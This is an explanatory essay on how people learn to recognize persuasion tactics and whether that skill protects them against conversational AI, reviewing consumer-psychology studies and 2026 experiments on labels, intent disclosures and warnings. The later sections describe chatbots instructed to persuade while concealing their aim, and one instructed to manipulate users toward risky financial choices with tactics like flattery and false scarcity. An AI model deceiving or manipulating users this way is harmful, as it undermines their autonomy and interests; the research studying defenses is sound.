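# How people learn to recognize persuasion tactics, and whether the skill works against conversational AI

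## How people learn to recognize persuasion

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about how, why and when others try to influence people, and about how to respond. Most adults have enough of it to explain why a supermarket puts sweets beside the till, why a film star appears in a perfume advertisement, and what a caller who urgently asks for a bank password probably wants. Few of them studied the subject; they learned it over years of shopping, watching television and occasionally losing money. This knowledge leads them to discount a salesman's compliment or hang up on the caller.

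Since the 1990s, consumer psychologists have studied what people know about persuasion tactics, mostly in advertising and selling. This knowledge now also matters in conversations with AI. Conversational AI systems are built on a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of writing) and answer a person in ordinary language over several turns. A company, a political campaign or a fraudster can instruct such a system to argue for something. Researchers disagree about how far knowledge from the older settings helps the person chatting with it. One view is that the skill works on AI once the intent to persuade is visible. Another is that a chat with an AI does not trigger the skill. A third is that recognizing tactics never protected people much, even against human sellers. Judging between these views requires knowing what the skill consists of and what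 has to happen before it helps anyone.

### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

The standard account comes from Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. Earlier research had mostly taken the persuader's perspective, asking which messages and sources change which attitudes. In Friestad and Wright's model, the target of a persuasion attempt also has goals and uses knowledge to pursue them. The persuasion agent is whoever the target believes is behind the attempt, such as a seller, a brand, a fraudster or, nowadays, a chatbot.

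The target of persuasion draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject, such as a product or political issue. Agent knowledge is about the particular persuader, including how competent and honest they are and what they stand to gain. Persuasion knowledge is more general and covers which tactics persuaders use, how those tactics affect people, which ones are fair, and how to respond. The persuader draws on the same kinds of knowledge, but with knowledge about the target in place of agent knowledge.

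An invented example shows how the three kinds of knowledge work together. Ana is shopping for a used car. She knows roughly what the model sells for and that this one will soon need a new timing belt (topic knowledge). She also knows that the first dealership has decent reviews and pays its staff on commission (agent knowledge). The salesman there asks where she grew up and says his wife comes from the same town. Ana thinks this is a nice coincidence and finds him easier to talk to afterwards. At a second dealership the salesman says he has a cousin in her town, and at a third he says he used to spend his summers there. Around this point Ana concludes that salespeople look for something in common because customers find it harder to refuse someone they like. That belief is a piece of persuasion knowledge, and she will still have it the next time someone selling something asks where she is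 from.

Friestad and Wright call this shift a change of meaning. The target comes to see an act she had taken at face value as a tactic, and from then on she responds to it as one. Ana may discount the salesman's warmth. She may also wonder whether the praise for the gearbox at the first dealership was part of the same routine.

The model predicts Ana's behavior from what she believes the third salesman is doing, even if she is wrong and he really did spend his summers there. It calls a target's response "coping", which covers any attempt to keep control of the exchange and get what one came for. Ana can cope without refusing, since she came for a car and a salesman who wants her to like him may be willing to throw in a set of winter tyres.

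The clearest demonstration of a change of meaning comes from questions about intentions, which hardly anyone recognizes as a persuasion tactic. Asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it if they approve of it and less likely if they disapprove, which psychologists call the mere-measurement effect. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, suspected that the effect occurs because people don't see a survey question as an attempt to influence them. They asked some students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the coming week, and a week later asked how often they had done so. Students who had not been asked the first question reported flossing 6.4 times, compared with 10.0 times for those who had. The figure was 8.3 when a line below the question named the American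 Dental Association as its sponsor, and 1.8 when the line named an invented "Association of Dental Products Manufacturers".

The versions of the question differed only in the name under them. A separate group of students rated, from 1 to 7, how far the question was meant to change their behavior. They gave the unsponsored version 2.4, the version from a professional body 3.2 and the version from an interested trade group 5.9. A parallel question about eating fatty foods produced a similar pattern. Asking it cut consumption from 4.3 times a week to 2.0, but only to 3.7 when the question came from an invented fruit growers' association, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

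The groups were small, with around thirty-four marketing students to a question, and the students reported their own dental habits. The fall to 1.8, far below the figure for students who weren't asked, looks like a backlash. In a second experiment the corresponding fall was slight and could have been chance, so it is safer to conclude that a suspect sponsor cancels the effect and to leave open whether the backlash is real. Oddly, the students who saw through the question were resisting a push toward something good for them. A person who detects a motive has learned something about the persuader but does not yet know whether the advice is sound.

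### From childhood to adulthood

Children first learn to tell an advertisement from the programme around it. On television, jingles, breaks and changes of pace help them do this. A small child can often pick out an advertisement but still think its purpose is to show what the shops have in stock. Derbaix and Pecheux, in *A New Scale To Assess Children's Attitude Toward TV Advertising*, report that children begin to understand what advertising is for at about age eight, when they also begin to grow sceptical as they realize that some advertisements are untrue. The habit of looking for the motive behind an act seems to develop later, at around eleven.

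These ages are approximate and depend on what a researcher accepts as evidence of knowing. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* also reports that persuasion knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, but it cites several studies in which even young children had some basic understanding of marketers' tactics. A six-year-old who cannot explain why a cereal box has a cartoon tiger on it may still have noticed that the cereal in such boxes is disappointing. The evidence is mixed on whether any of this knowledge protects children.

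In adolescence, distrust of advertisers can be distinguished from understanding of what they do, though adults tend to conflate the two. *Adolescent Skepticism toward TV Advertising and Knowledge of Advertiser Tactics* (Boush, Friestad and Rose, 1994) reports measurements of both in middle-school students over a school year. Knowledge of tactics moved closer to adult understanding from grade to grade and during the year. Scepticism about advertisers' motives did not differ between grades, while disbelief of advertising claims rose during the year. The youngest students seem to have distrusted advertisers about as much as the older ones did while still learning how advertising works, so a twelve-year-old who says that all advertisements lie may be unable to explain how they persuade.

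Freeman and Shapiro, in *Tweens' Knowledge of Marketing Tactics*, found the two more closely linked in children just short of their teens. As these children became more aware of overt tactics, they also grew more sceptical that promotional messages are true, and the sceptical ones were more likely to avoid the message or dislike the brand. Freeman and Shapiro discuss covert marketing separately, using the example of a blog that appears to be written by a teenage consumer. A child needs to know more than what television advertisements are like to recognize such a blog as selling.

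To recognize advertising online, people also have to learn its formats. Lin, Laczniak and Vijayalakshmi (2022), in *Evaluating adolescents’ responses to internet ads*, compared internet ads that are easy to recognize with ads that are not. Adolescents needed both scepticism about advertising and internet literacy before they could use their persuasion knowledge to identify either kind. Their parents' guidance and internet skills also mattered. A teenager who distrusts advertising can still mistake a paid post for a friend's opinion if he does not know what paid posts look like.

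Adults keep learning about persuasion from what they buy, from conversation and from the news. Ana learned from three car dealers. Her brother may learn the same thing from hearing her complain, and a neighbour from a newspaper article on how dealerships train their staff. This learning never ends, because persuaders keep introducing new tactics. Chen Xing, a data scientist, gives a recent example in *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*. Followers of Instagram influencers at first took product posts for friendly recommendations, then saw them as persuasion once they learned about sponsorship and the "#ad" label. A tactic can therefore work well for some years and then become less effective as more people learn about it, so the results of an experiment on it may become outdated.

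Learning from an explanation, without going through the experience, takes the least effort of these routes. Williams and colleagues tested it by giving 108 students what looked like the abstract of a research article. Some read about the mere-measurement effect, in which asking people how likely they are to do something influences whether they do it, and others read about an unrelated topic. All then read about Teach for America, a programme that recruits new graduates as teachers, and some answered a question about how likely they were to join it. The question had less influence on the behavior of students who had just read about the effect. One paragraph was enough to make them see an ordinary question as a tactic, but they only had to remember it for a few minutes, in the same room, which is much easier than remembering it months later in a shop.

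How useful Ana's lesson is outside a car dealership depends on transfer, the use of a skill learned in one setting, such as advertising, in a different one, such as a chat with an AI. Ana has learned that salespeople play up what they have in common with a customer. The model does not guarantee that she will notice the same tactic when an advertisement casts an actress who dresses and talks like her, or when a stranger on a dating site loves all the same films. Her belief could be as broad as "people who want something from me look for common ground" or as narrow as "car salesmen ask where you are from".

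Some evidence suggests that narrow lessons have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues (2021) found that training consumers to spot one advertising tactic can leave them more vulnerable to others they would otherwise have recognized, such as an inconspicuous footnote that limits the offer. They explain that people have several vigilance goals at once, some broader than others. Someone intent on catching one trick may, it seems, neglect the broader goal of not being misled.

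Most research has stayed close to traditional media advertising, where it began. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) count the research's applicability to such advertising as a major strength, but argue that it should now move on to content marketing, where a company publishes useful or entertaining material, such as a recipe blog, in place of an advertisement. They also want more theory about why the known effects occur. If researchers still need to study whether the findings apply to content marketing, nobody should assume that they apply to chatbots, which are even less like traditional advertising.

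### Measuring what people know

Researchers may measure how much persuasion knowledge a person has in general, or whether that knowledge is active at a given moment, such as while the person watches an advertisement or talks to a salesperson.

A short questionnaire by Bearden, Hardesty and Rose (2001) is meant to measure general persuasion knowledge. It has six statements, such as "I can tell when an offer has strings attached". Scores correlate with behavior, and high scorers are, for example, more inclined to ask themselves why a persuader has used a rhetorical question. But the questionnaire is part of a larger scale of consumer self-confidence, and it measures people's confidence that they can recognize persuasion. It doesn't test whether they can, so someone who wrongly believes that he sees through every sales gimmick will score very high.

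To study persuasion knowledge in the momentary sense, researchers usually show people a message and then ask about it. In a typical study, *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents*, adolescents saw an item about a brand called Alive Shoes within a television programme. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that the item was advertising (the average was 5.4) and that it was meant to make them like the brand, to sell the shoes and to influence them (5.3 for the three together). The researchers call this conceptual persuasion knowledge. The adolescents also rated how honest, trustworthy, convincing and credible the item was, and low ratings counted as attitudinal persuasion knowledge. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* (2026) makes nearly the same division, between a conceptual and an "evaluative" kind.

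If the attitudinal half counts finding a message unconvincing as persuasion knowledge, then a result showing that persuasion knowledge makes people harder to convince is partly true by definition. The conceptual half has less of this problem, but a researcher who asks people whether an item was meant to influence them may make them suspicious when they were not before.

The attitudinal measures rest on the assumption that people who know about persuasion tactics also distrust them. *Priming Skepticism* finds the same assumption in experiments, where researchers have often used scepticism-focused material to bring persuasion knowledge to mind and then observed scepticism. But people also trust some of the tactics they know about. In the four studies of *Beyond Skepticism*, drawing on persuasion knowledge could make people see a persuader as more credible. For example, a shopper who notices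 that a company is spending heavily to promote a new product may infer that the company has faith in it, and become suspicious only if the spending looks desperate.

Williams and colleagues measured suspicion of persuasion without asking people about it. In their third experiment, students sat at a computer and pressed one key if a word was good and another if it was bad, as fast as they could. The words included "suspicious", "manipulate" and "coerce". People respond faster to words related to an idea that is already on their minds. Students who had just answered a question from a sponsor with a stake in the answer, with nothing to distract them, took 0.94 seconds on these words. Students whose question had no sponsor took 1.12 seconds. The method doesn't reveal what the researcher is studying, but it needs a laboratory and a computer, and most studies use ratings instead.

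### When people use what they know

A person can know a persuasion tactic and still fail to think of it when someone uses it on them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied this in encounters with a salesperson. They proposed that people's use of what they know depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A customer has less to spare than an onlooker, who only has to watch, because the customer must follow what the salesperson is saying, think of answers and decide about the purchase.

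Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes an experiment that used flattery as the test. A salesperson who compliments a customer's looks before a purchase has an obvious motive. After the customer has paid, a motive comes less readily to mind. Busy customers and unoccupied observers both took the motive into account in judging the salesperson when it was easy to see. When it was harder to see, the busy customers judged the salesperson more sincere than the observers did, even though the customers were the ones with money at stake.

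People form a first impression quickly and with little effort (the salesperson seems nice). Correcting it for a possible motive (she is on commission) takes more effort, so a busy person may stop at the impression. Anything that readily brings the motive to mind makes the correction easier. According to Chen Xing's notes, busy customers became more suspicious after material unrelated to the shop reminded them of persuasion motives, but not after reminders of tactics in general.

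Campbell and Kirmani measured how sincere the salesperson seemed. The second experiment by Williams and colleagues is better evidence of what people then do. It repeated the questions about flossing and fatty foods, but half the students had to count their own eye blinks while they read and answered. The table shows how many times students reported doing each thing in the following week.

| | No question | Question, no sponsor | Question from a professional body | Question from an interested trade group |
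|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flossing, full attention | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Flossing, counting blinks | 2.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Fatty foods, full attention | 6.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Fatty foods, counting blinks | 7.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Counting blinks made a reliable difference only in the last column, where it removed the defence almost completely. Distracted students responded to the trade group's question much as they would have to an unsponsored one. The individual figures are not very trustworthy, because each group had only about fifteen students and the usual rate of flossing was less than half that in the first experiment. But the pattern held for both behaviors and appeared again in the third experiment, which did not rely on students' reports. An assistant secretly noted whether students took chocolate chip cookies or rice cakes at a supposed taste test. Among students with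 full attention, 37% of those who had answered an unsponsored question about fatty foods took the cookies, compared with 78% of those whose question came from "Organic Food Growers of America". Among students who were counting blinks, 39% of those who had answered that sponsor's question took the cookies.

The distracted students had apparently read the sponsor's name. In a pretest, 79% of distracted students could pick it out of a list afterwards, compared with 86% of the others. The pretest had only 28 people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. If both groups did register the name equally well, then distraction kept students from working out what it meant.

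### Noticing, judging and resisting

These results make more sense once one separates three steps that the phrase "seeing through it" runs together.

Noticing is realizing that someone is trying to persuade. The distracted students in the trade association example seem not to have noticed. Judging is deciding whether the tactic is fair, whether the persuader is sincere, and whether the claim might be true anyway. A person can notice an attempt and judge it favourably, like the shopper who takes heavy promotion as a sign of quality. Resisting, if one wants to, is keeping the attempt from changing what one believes or does, and it takes skills of its own. In interviews and experiments from 2004, Kirmani and Campbell identified fifteen strategies that consumers use with salespeople. Several, such as reading up on the product or bringing a friend along, only work for someone who has seen the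 attempt coming. Others, such as testing the salesperson's knowledge or stating a price range at the start, are ways to get more help from him.

Noticing a persuasion attempt, judging it and resisting it are separate steps, and measuring one reveals little about the others. Asking people "was this advertising?" measures whether they noticed the attempt, and sincerity ratings measure how they judged it. To measure resistance, a study has to record what people end up believing, choosing or paying.

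How much noticing is worth can be put in a formula. Let n be the share of people who notice the attempt, r the rate at which the persuader succeeds among those who notice, and u the rate among the rest. Then

share persuaded = n × r + (1 − n) × u

How much a warning reduces persuasion depends partly on how much noticing a sales pitch helps people resist it. In a hypothetical example, a pitch persuades 60% of people who do not notice it and 30% of those who do. If a warning raises the share who notice from 20% to 80%, the share persuaded falls from 54% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60%) to 36% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%). If the pitch instead persuades 55% of those who notice it, the same warning lowers the share persuaded only from 59% to 56%.

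A warning's benefit is the rise in n, the share of people who notice the attempt, multiplied by the gap between u and r, the shares persuaded among those who don't notice and those who do. In the first case, a 60-point rise times a 30-point gap gives a benefit of 18 points. In the second, the gap is only 5 points, so the benefit is 3 points. A researcher who reports only that a label made far more people recognize the attempt has measured the rise in n but not the gap. If noticing makes people trust the persuader more, as can happen in *Beyond Skepticism*, the gap can be negative, in which case the warning helps the persuader. For example, if r is 65% and u is still 60%, the warning raises the share persuaded from 61% to 64%.

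Two cautions apply when using real figures. First, some people would have complied without being persuaded. In the taste test, 17% of undistracted students took rice cakes although nobody had asked them about fatty foods, and a fair count of the persuaded has to allow for them. Second, and more troublesome, people who notice a tactic without help are probably more suspicious or better informed than people who notice only after a warning. If a survey finds that the noticers gave in less often, part of that gap may come from these differences, and getting everyone else to notice would then achieve less than the survey suggests. To measure the effect of noticing itself, an experimenter has to assign the warning at random.

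### What is different about conversational AI

Much of what people learn about persuasion is tied to the places where they learned it. Children start with advertising breaks, and adults know showrooms and sales calls. In each of these settings, something separates the persuasion attempt from what surrounds it. A conversation with an AI may have no separable advertisement. A recommendation for one brand of running shoe can appear in the middle of a sensible answer about knee pain, in the same tone and typeface. The adolescents studied by Lin and colleagues needed extra knowledge to identify advertising on a web page, even though the page contained an advertisement they could find.

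A chatbot can also be an adaptive persuader, which changes its arguments, tone or offers in response to what the target says or reveals. Good salespeople have always done this, so in that respect a chatbot is closer to Ana's car dealer than to a television commercial. A commercial is repeated and is the same for everyone, so people can compare notes and learn to recognize it. Ana recognized the home-town remark because three men made versions of it. If a system finds a different approach for each customer, or drops an approach as soon as a customer objects, people have less repetition to learn from, and what they learn from many such conversations is an open question. Adaptation could also raise r in the formula toward u without changing the share of people who notice, because a target who notices one tactic and pushes back may meet another.

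Persuasion can also be harder to recognize when it comes from a helper. People usually open a chat with an AI because they want something done, and it usually does it. Salespeople help too, but customers expect them to sell and are wary from the start. Friends, relatives and teachers persuade only occasionally, and people tend to recognize it late, sometimes after assuming the other person was just being nice. The hardest cases mix the roles, such as a tutor who explains algebra well and also wants to sell ten more lessons. By Campbell and Kirmani's reasoning, a helper's ulterior motive does not come readily to mind, and a person busy with the task they brought to the chat has little capacity left to look for it.

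That makes it plausible that conversation lowers people's guard, but some evidence points the other way. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked people to imagine choosing a restaurant and varied how they learned about its sanitary inspection grade. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp. Others got the information through a conversation, presented as a recorded phone call with the restaurant, an unfolding written chat or a script. In some versions, the Google Assistant, a voice assistant, gave the answers. When the grade was missing, people in the conversation groups rated the restaurant lower than those who saw the Yelp page and were more likely to remember that something had been withheld. Another experiment, about hiring a dog-walker, gave the same result.

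Gurney and colleagues attribute this to habits of ordinary conversation. Listeners infer what a speaker means partly from what the speaker leaves unsaid, and a blank in a table does not prompt that kind of reasoning. Conversation can therefore activate persuasion knowledge as well as suppress it, even when one party is a machine. But their participants were mostly following an exchange between a customer and someone else, so they were more like Campbell and Kirmani's unoccupied observers than their busy customers. They also became suspicious because an answer was missing, which is one of the most visible tactics. A chatbot that answers every question fully but slightly favors one product each time leaves no such gap.

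## The view that the skill works on AI once the intent to persuade is visible

Ana's lesson about salespeople who look for common ground also applies when the seller is a chatbot. If the chatbot on a fourth dealership's website says that this car model is popular in her home town, she can discount the remark as she would a salesman's. She only has to know that the dealership told the chatbot to sell the car.

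The argument that the skill transfers to AI depends on people being able to see the intent to persuade. Most persuasion knowledge concerns motives and tactics, which stay much the same from one medium to the next. A one-sided choice of evidence, for example, is just as one-sided in a chat as in a leaflet. But a chat may give no sign that someone is trying to persuade. If this view is right, telling people about the attempt should make them resist, while telling them only that they are talking to a machine should have little effect. Three experiments published between August and October 2026 fit that prediction, and older research on human persuaders gave good reason to expect it.

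### What a warning does

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tested whether warning people about a persuasion attempt makes them harder to persuade. In a typical experiment, researchers tell students that they are about to hear an argument for, say, a new compulsory exam. After the argument, they compare these students' opinions with those of students who heard it without a warning. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 such studies and found that warned participants were on average 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary within a group). If opinions follow a bell curve, about 65% of warned people were less persuaded than the average unwarned person.

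Studies that told people only that someone would try to persuade them found about as much resistance as studies that named the topic and the position. This suggests that people can defend themselves without knowing in advance which arguments are coming, which supports the idea that the skill transfers. But the warnings protected people only partly. In seven studies that included a group given neither a warning nor an argument, the warned participants ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position than this group.

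Warned people seem to resist by thinking up objections. In two 1977 experiments, Petty and Cacioppo had participants write down their thoughts between the warning and the argument. By Wood and Quinn's calculation, these participants finished about 0.75 standard deviations further from the persuader's position than people who had heard no argument, so the argument had backfired. The experiments were small, with 120 and 45 people in the comparisons, and writing down one's thoughts probably strengthens the effect of a warning. When researchers in three other studies gave people an unrelated task after the warning, the warning had no detectable effect. Counting eye blinks, another unrelated task, had much the same effect on the students who read a suspect sponsor's name.

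People also have to care about the subject. In six experiments, researchers varied how much the topic mattered to listeners, for example by telling them that a new university rule would take effect immediately or years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and by 0.01 when it didn't.

When researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the argument, people had already moved toward the persuader's position by 0.37 standard deviations. They moved mainly when they expected to hear from an expert, and hardly at all when they expected a peer. The shift disappeared if the researchers then announced that the talk was cancelled. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by conceding a little beforehand. A chatbot that people regard as an expert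 might produce the same early shift, though in the older studies the shift did not last once people had heard the argument.

### Vigilance by default

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas" (quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*). His reasoning is partly evolutionary. A listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit, so a species that depends on talk must also have ways of checking it. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is well informed and has their interests at heart.

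If Mercier is right, people can judge chatbots with the checks they already use, as long as they have the information those checks depend on. A customer can usually guess a car salesman's motive from his job, but nothing in a chat window shows who wrote the chatbot's instructions. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict accepts that people tend to resist persuasion but thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation works. The experiments with AI support part of each position.

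### A label and a disclosure compared

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two kinds of notice. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults gave their opinion of one policy proposal, drawn at random from 60. Each person then chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and gave their opinion again. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide its aim.

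About a third of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. Another third first saw a card with an AI-identity label, identifying their conversation partner as a chatbot and not a person. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message during the chat. The remaining participants saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. They read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", along with the position it would argue for and a quotation of its instructions, including the one about hiding its aim. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice.

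| | No notice | AI-identity label | Label plus intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked with an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Persuasion knowledge during the chat (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Arguing back in their heads (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

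The label made no detectable difference to persuasion. Adjusted for people's initial opinions, the gap between the label and no notice was 0.06 points, and the experiment was large enough that a true effect of more than about two points is unlikely. Disclosing the intent to persuade roughly halved the shift in opinion, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies.

The other rows of the table suggest how people resisted. Those who saw the intent disclosure were more aware of the attempt to persuade them, looked harder for flaws and were about twice as likely to disagree openly. They were hardly angrier than the others, so they seem to have resisted more by raising objections, as Petty and Cacioppo's participants did, than out of indignation. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions after people had given their final opinion. People who noticed that their opinion hadn't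 changed may have concluded from this that they had been arguing back.

The result is better than expected from older research, in which warnings did nothing for people who did not care about the topic. Participants here rated the importance of their policy at only about 43 out of 100. Perhaps having to write replies keeps people thinking more than listening to a speech does.

Afterwards, 79.1% of the people who had seen the disclosure remembered it, and 1.4% of those who had seen only the label wrongly remembered seeing it. The disclosure therefore raised recall by 77.7 percentage points, and in this analysis it reduced the average shift in opinion by 6.66 points. If it affected only the people who recalled it, the reduction among them was 6.66 ÷ 0.777, or about 8.6 points. If they would otherwise have moved about 13 points, as the label-only group did, they still moved four or five, so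 knowing the chatbot's purpose made them harder to persuade but not immune.

### Why the label fails

The simplest explanation is that participants already knew what the label disclosed. Almost everyone in the group without a label realized they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them remembered a label they had not been shown. Among those who did see the label, 97.8% recalled it, so they had not overlooked it.

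Learning that a persuader is an AI may not give people much reason to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment in which dialogues with an AI were about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. They also cite work showing that labeling written messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the label adds to people's agent knowledge, but people can't learn from it whether the AI is an impartial adviser or a paid advocate.

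European law has so far concentrated on identity. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI. The law does not prescribe a particular design, and the label in the experiment was probably more prominent than many that companies will use. A separate EU regulation on political advertising goes further by requiring advertisers to label political ads, name the sponsor, and explain the targeting when they use personal data for it. That regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it offers a better model for them. They think identity labels could still be useful in social media feeds, where readers may not know whether a person or a program wrote a post.

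The intent disclosure told participants that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, in which direction and by what method, and that it had been instructed not to admit this. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these facts. An instruction to conceal looks worse than an ordinary aim to persuade, so a campaign whose chatbot was open about its purpose might lose less of its persuasive effect. A "Sponsored" label alone has failed to protect people, so hinting at a commercial motive is not always enough.

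### A warning about AI in general

Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a much vaguer notice in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present evidence selectively, and that developers or users can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It did not mention what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

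Two studies included 3,208 Americans in all. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, they discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the person's initial position, except that for people near the middle of the scale the researchers chose its side at random. Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%.

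The effect was smaller in absolute terms than the 48% figure makes it sound. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warnings reduced the change in people's answers by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. However, the warnings may have stopped more than 48% of the real persuasion. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot argued against people's initial answers, this drift counted as persuasion, though no warning could have prevented it.

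Some participants in the second study also saw a sentence stating which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue for. This specific warning lowered the shift by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference well within chance. Both estimates are imprecise, so the extra sentence could still have some effect. But the similarity matches Wood and Quinn's finding that a warning of persuasion alone works about as well as one that names the position.

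Neither Orchinik and Rand's general warning nor the AI-identity label contains any information about the particular chatbot's instructions, but only the warning worked. The comparison is loose because the two notices come from different experiments in different countries, but it suggests that mentioning motives is what matters. The warning's success is also the best evidence for transfer in these experiments, because people had to apply a general fact about persuasion by AI to their own conversation, and many appear to have done so.

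### Notices during the conversation

Both of those notices came before the chat. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a notice that interrupted the chat. Its 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging the person toward risky financial decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

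For half the participants, an interface called DISARM appeared after the chatbot's third reply. It displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and tagged the replies that used a tactic, including earlier ones. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be influencing them, and the hidden incentive behind it. The interface kept tagging replies until the chat ended, after seven to ten messages from the participant.

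Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's good intentions less, rating their trust at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.0 for those without it. The tags on earlier replies produce the change of meaning that Friestad and Wright described, but with outside help.

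The experiments differ in too many ways for the gap between 78% and 48% or 50% to show that naming tactics works better than disclosing an intent. DISARM's participants dealt with a chatbot that worked against their interests, so they may have had better reasons to back away than people who heard a decent argument about housing. Smith and colleagues also tested the tags, the explanations and the summary of the conversation together, so any of these could account for most of the effect.

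Participants mostly resisted without saying so. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages that participants wrote while using DISARM, including those sent before the first notice. About 40% contained no pushback, 28% argued with the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People can evidently stay polite to a manipulator while believing it less. Participants who pushed back less tended to move further in the chatbot's direction, but that may only be because people who were being persuaded saw no reason to object.

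### Who does the noticing

In all three experiments, the researchers told people what to notice, or at least what to look for. Because they assigned these notices at random, the results show that recognizing the attempt makes people harder for an AI to persuade. In the formula for the share persuaded, the gap between u and r is substantial. But the experiments provide much less information about n, the share who would notice the attempt without help.

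In the UK experiment, participants who saw no notice scored 4.63 out of 7 on persuasion knowledge, so many must have had some idea of what the chatbot was doing, yet they still moved 12.6 points. They may have worked it out late, perhaps only when they read the questions about it. Or a vague suspicion may be too weak to make people argue back, whereas a plain statement of the chatbot's instructions would remove the doubt. Unaided participants in the DISARM experiment rated the chatbot's advice as somewhat biased (4.3 out of 7) but mostly trusted its intentions.

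People recognize persuasion tactics more easily when the tactics are crude. Smith and colleagues first tried their interface on twelve volunteers from their own networks, most of whom had or were pursuing a postgraduate degree. The early chatbot was so blatant that participants often saw through it without help and had little use for the tags. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. One volunteer described sensing that the chatbot was pushing them without knowing how. Unaided persuasion knowledge may not get people much further than that against a careful persuader.

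Identifying a subtle tactic is hard even for experts. DISARM avoided the problem by reading the chatbot's plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. No outside program would have access to such a plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task agreed with them barely more than chance. If people who have studied the list of tactics often disagree about which one a reply uses, a user who has never seen the list will seldom be able to name it. She may still notice that something is wrong, and the results with the general warning suggest that this is enough to help.

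Some people resist AI without being warned. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants told it that it believed whatever it read, or that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". This is the kind of vigilance Mercier describes, but the participants were questioning the chatbot's judgment, not its motives or tactics. Resistance also played its largest part among those most invested in a conspiracy theory, so vigilance was protecting beliefs that were probably false.

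The evidence is weaker for Mercier's stronger claim, that changing people's minds takes long-established trust and sound arguments. An unfamiliar chatbot moved opinions by more than 12 points in a few minutes. His defenders could reply that it used facts and reasons, which a vigilant listener should accept, but such facts are not always accurate. In an earlier experiment that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe, the persuasion instructions that they later borrowed made GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims holding up under a fact-check compared with 78% under other instructions. People can judge during a chat whether an argument is coherent, but they can rarely verify its statistics. The evidence still supports a weaker version of Mercier's claim, that people have sensible checks and apply them to AI when someone tells them it intends to persuade.

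### Repetition and honest persuaders

Every participant in these experiments saw the notice for the first time and gave a final opinion minutes later. Wardle and colleagues observe that most research on AI persuasion measures this kind of short-term change, and that researchers rarely ask what people think the chatbot is, including whose interests it serves. A notice might work well on someone who had assumed the chatbot was neutral and do little for someone who already thought it spoke for a company.

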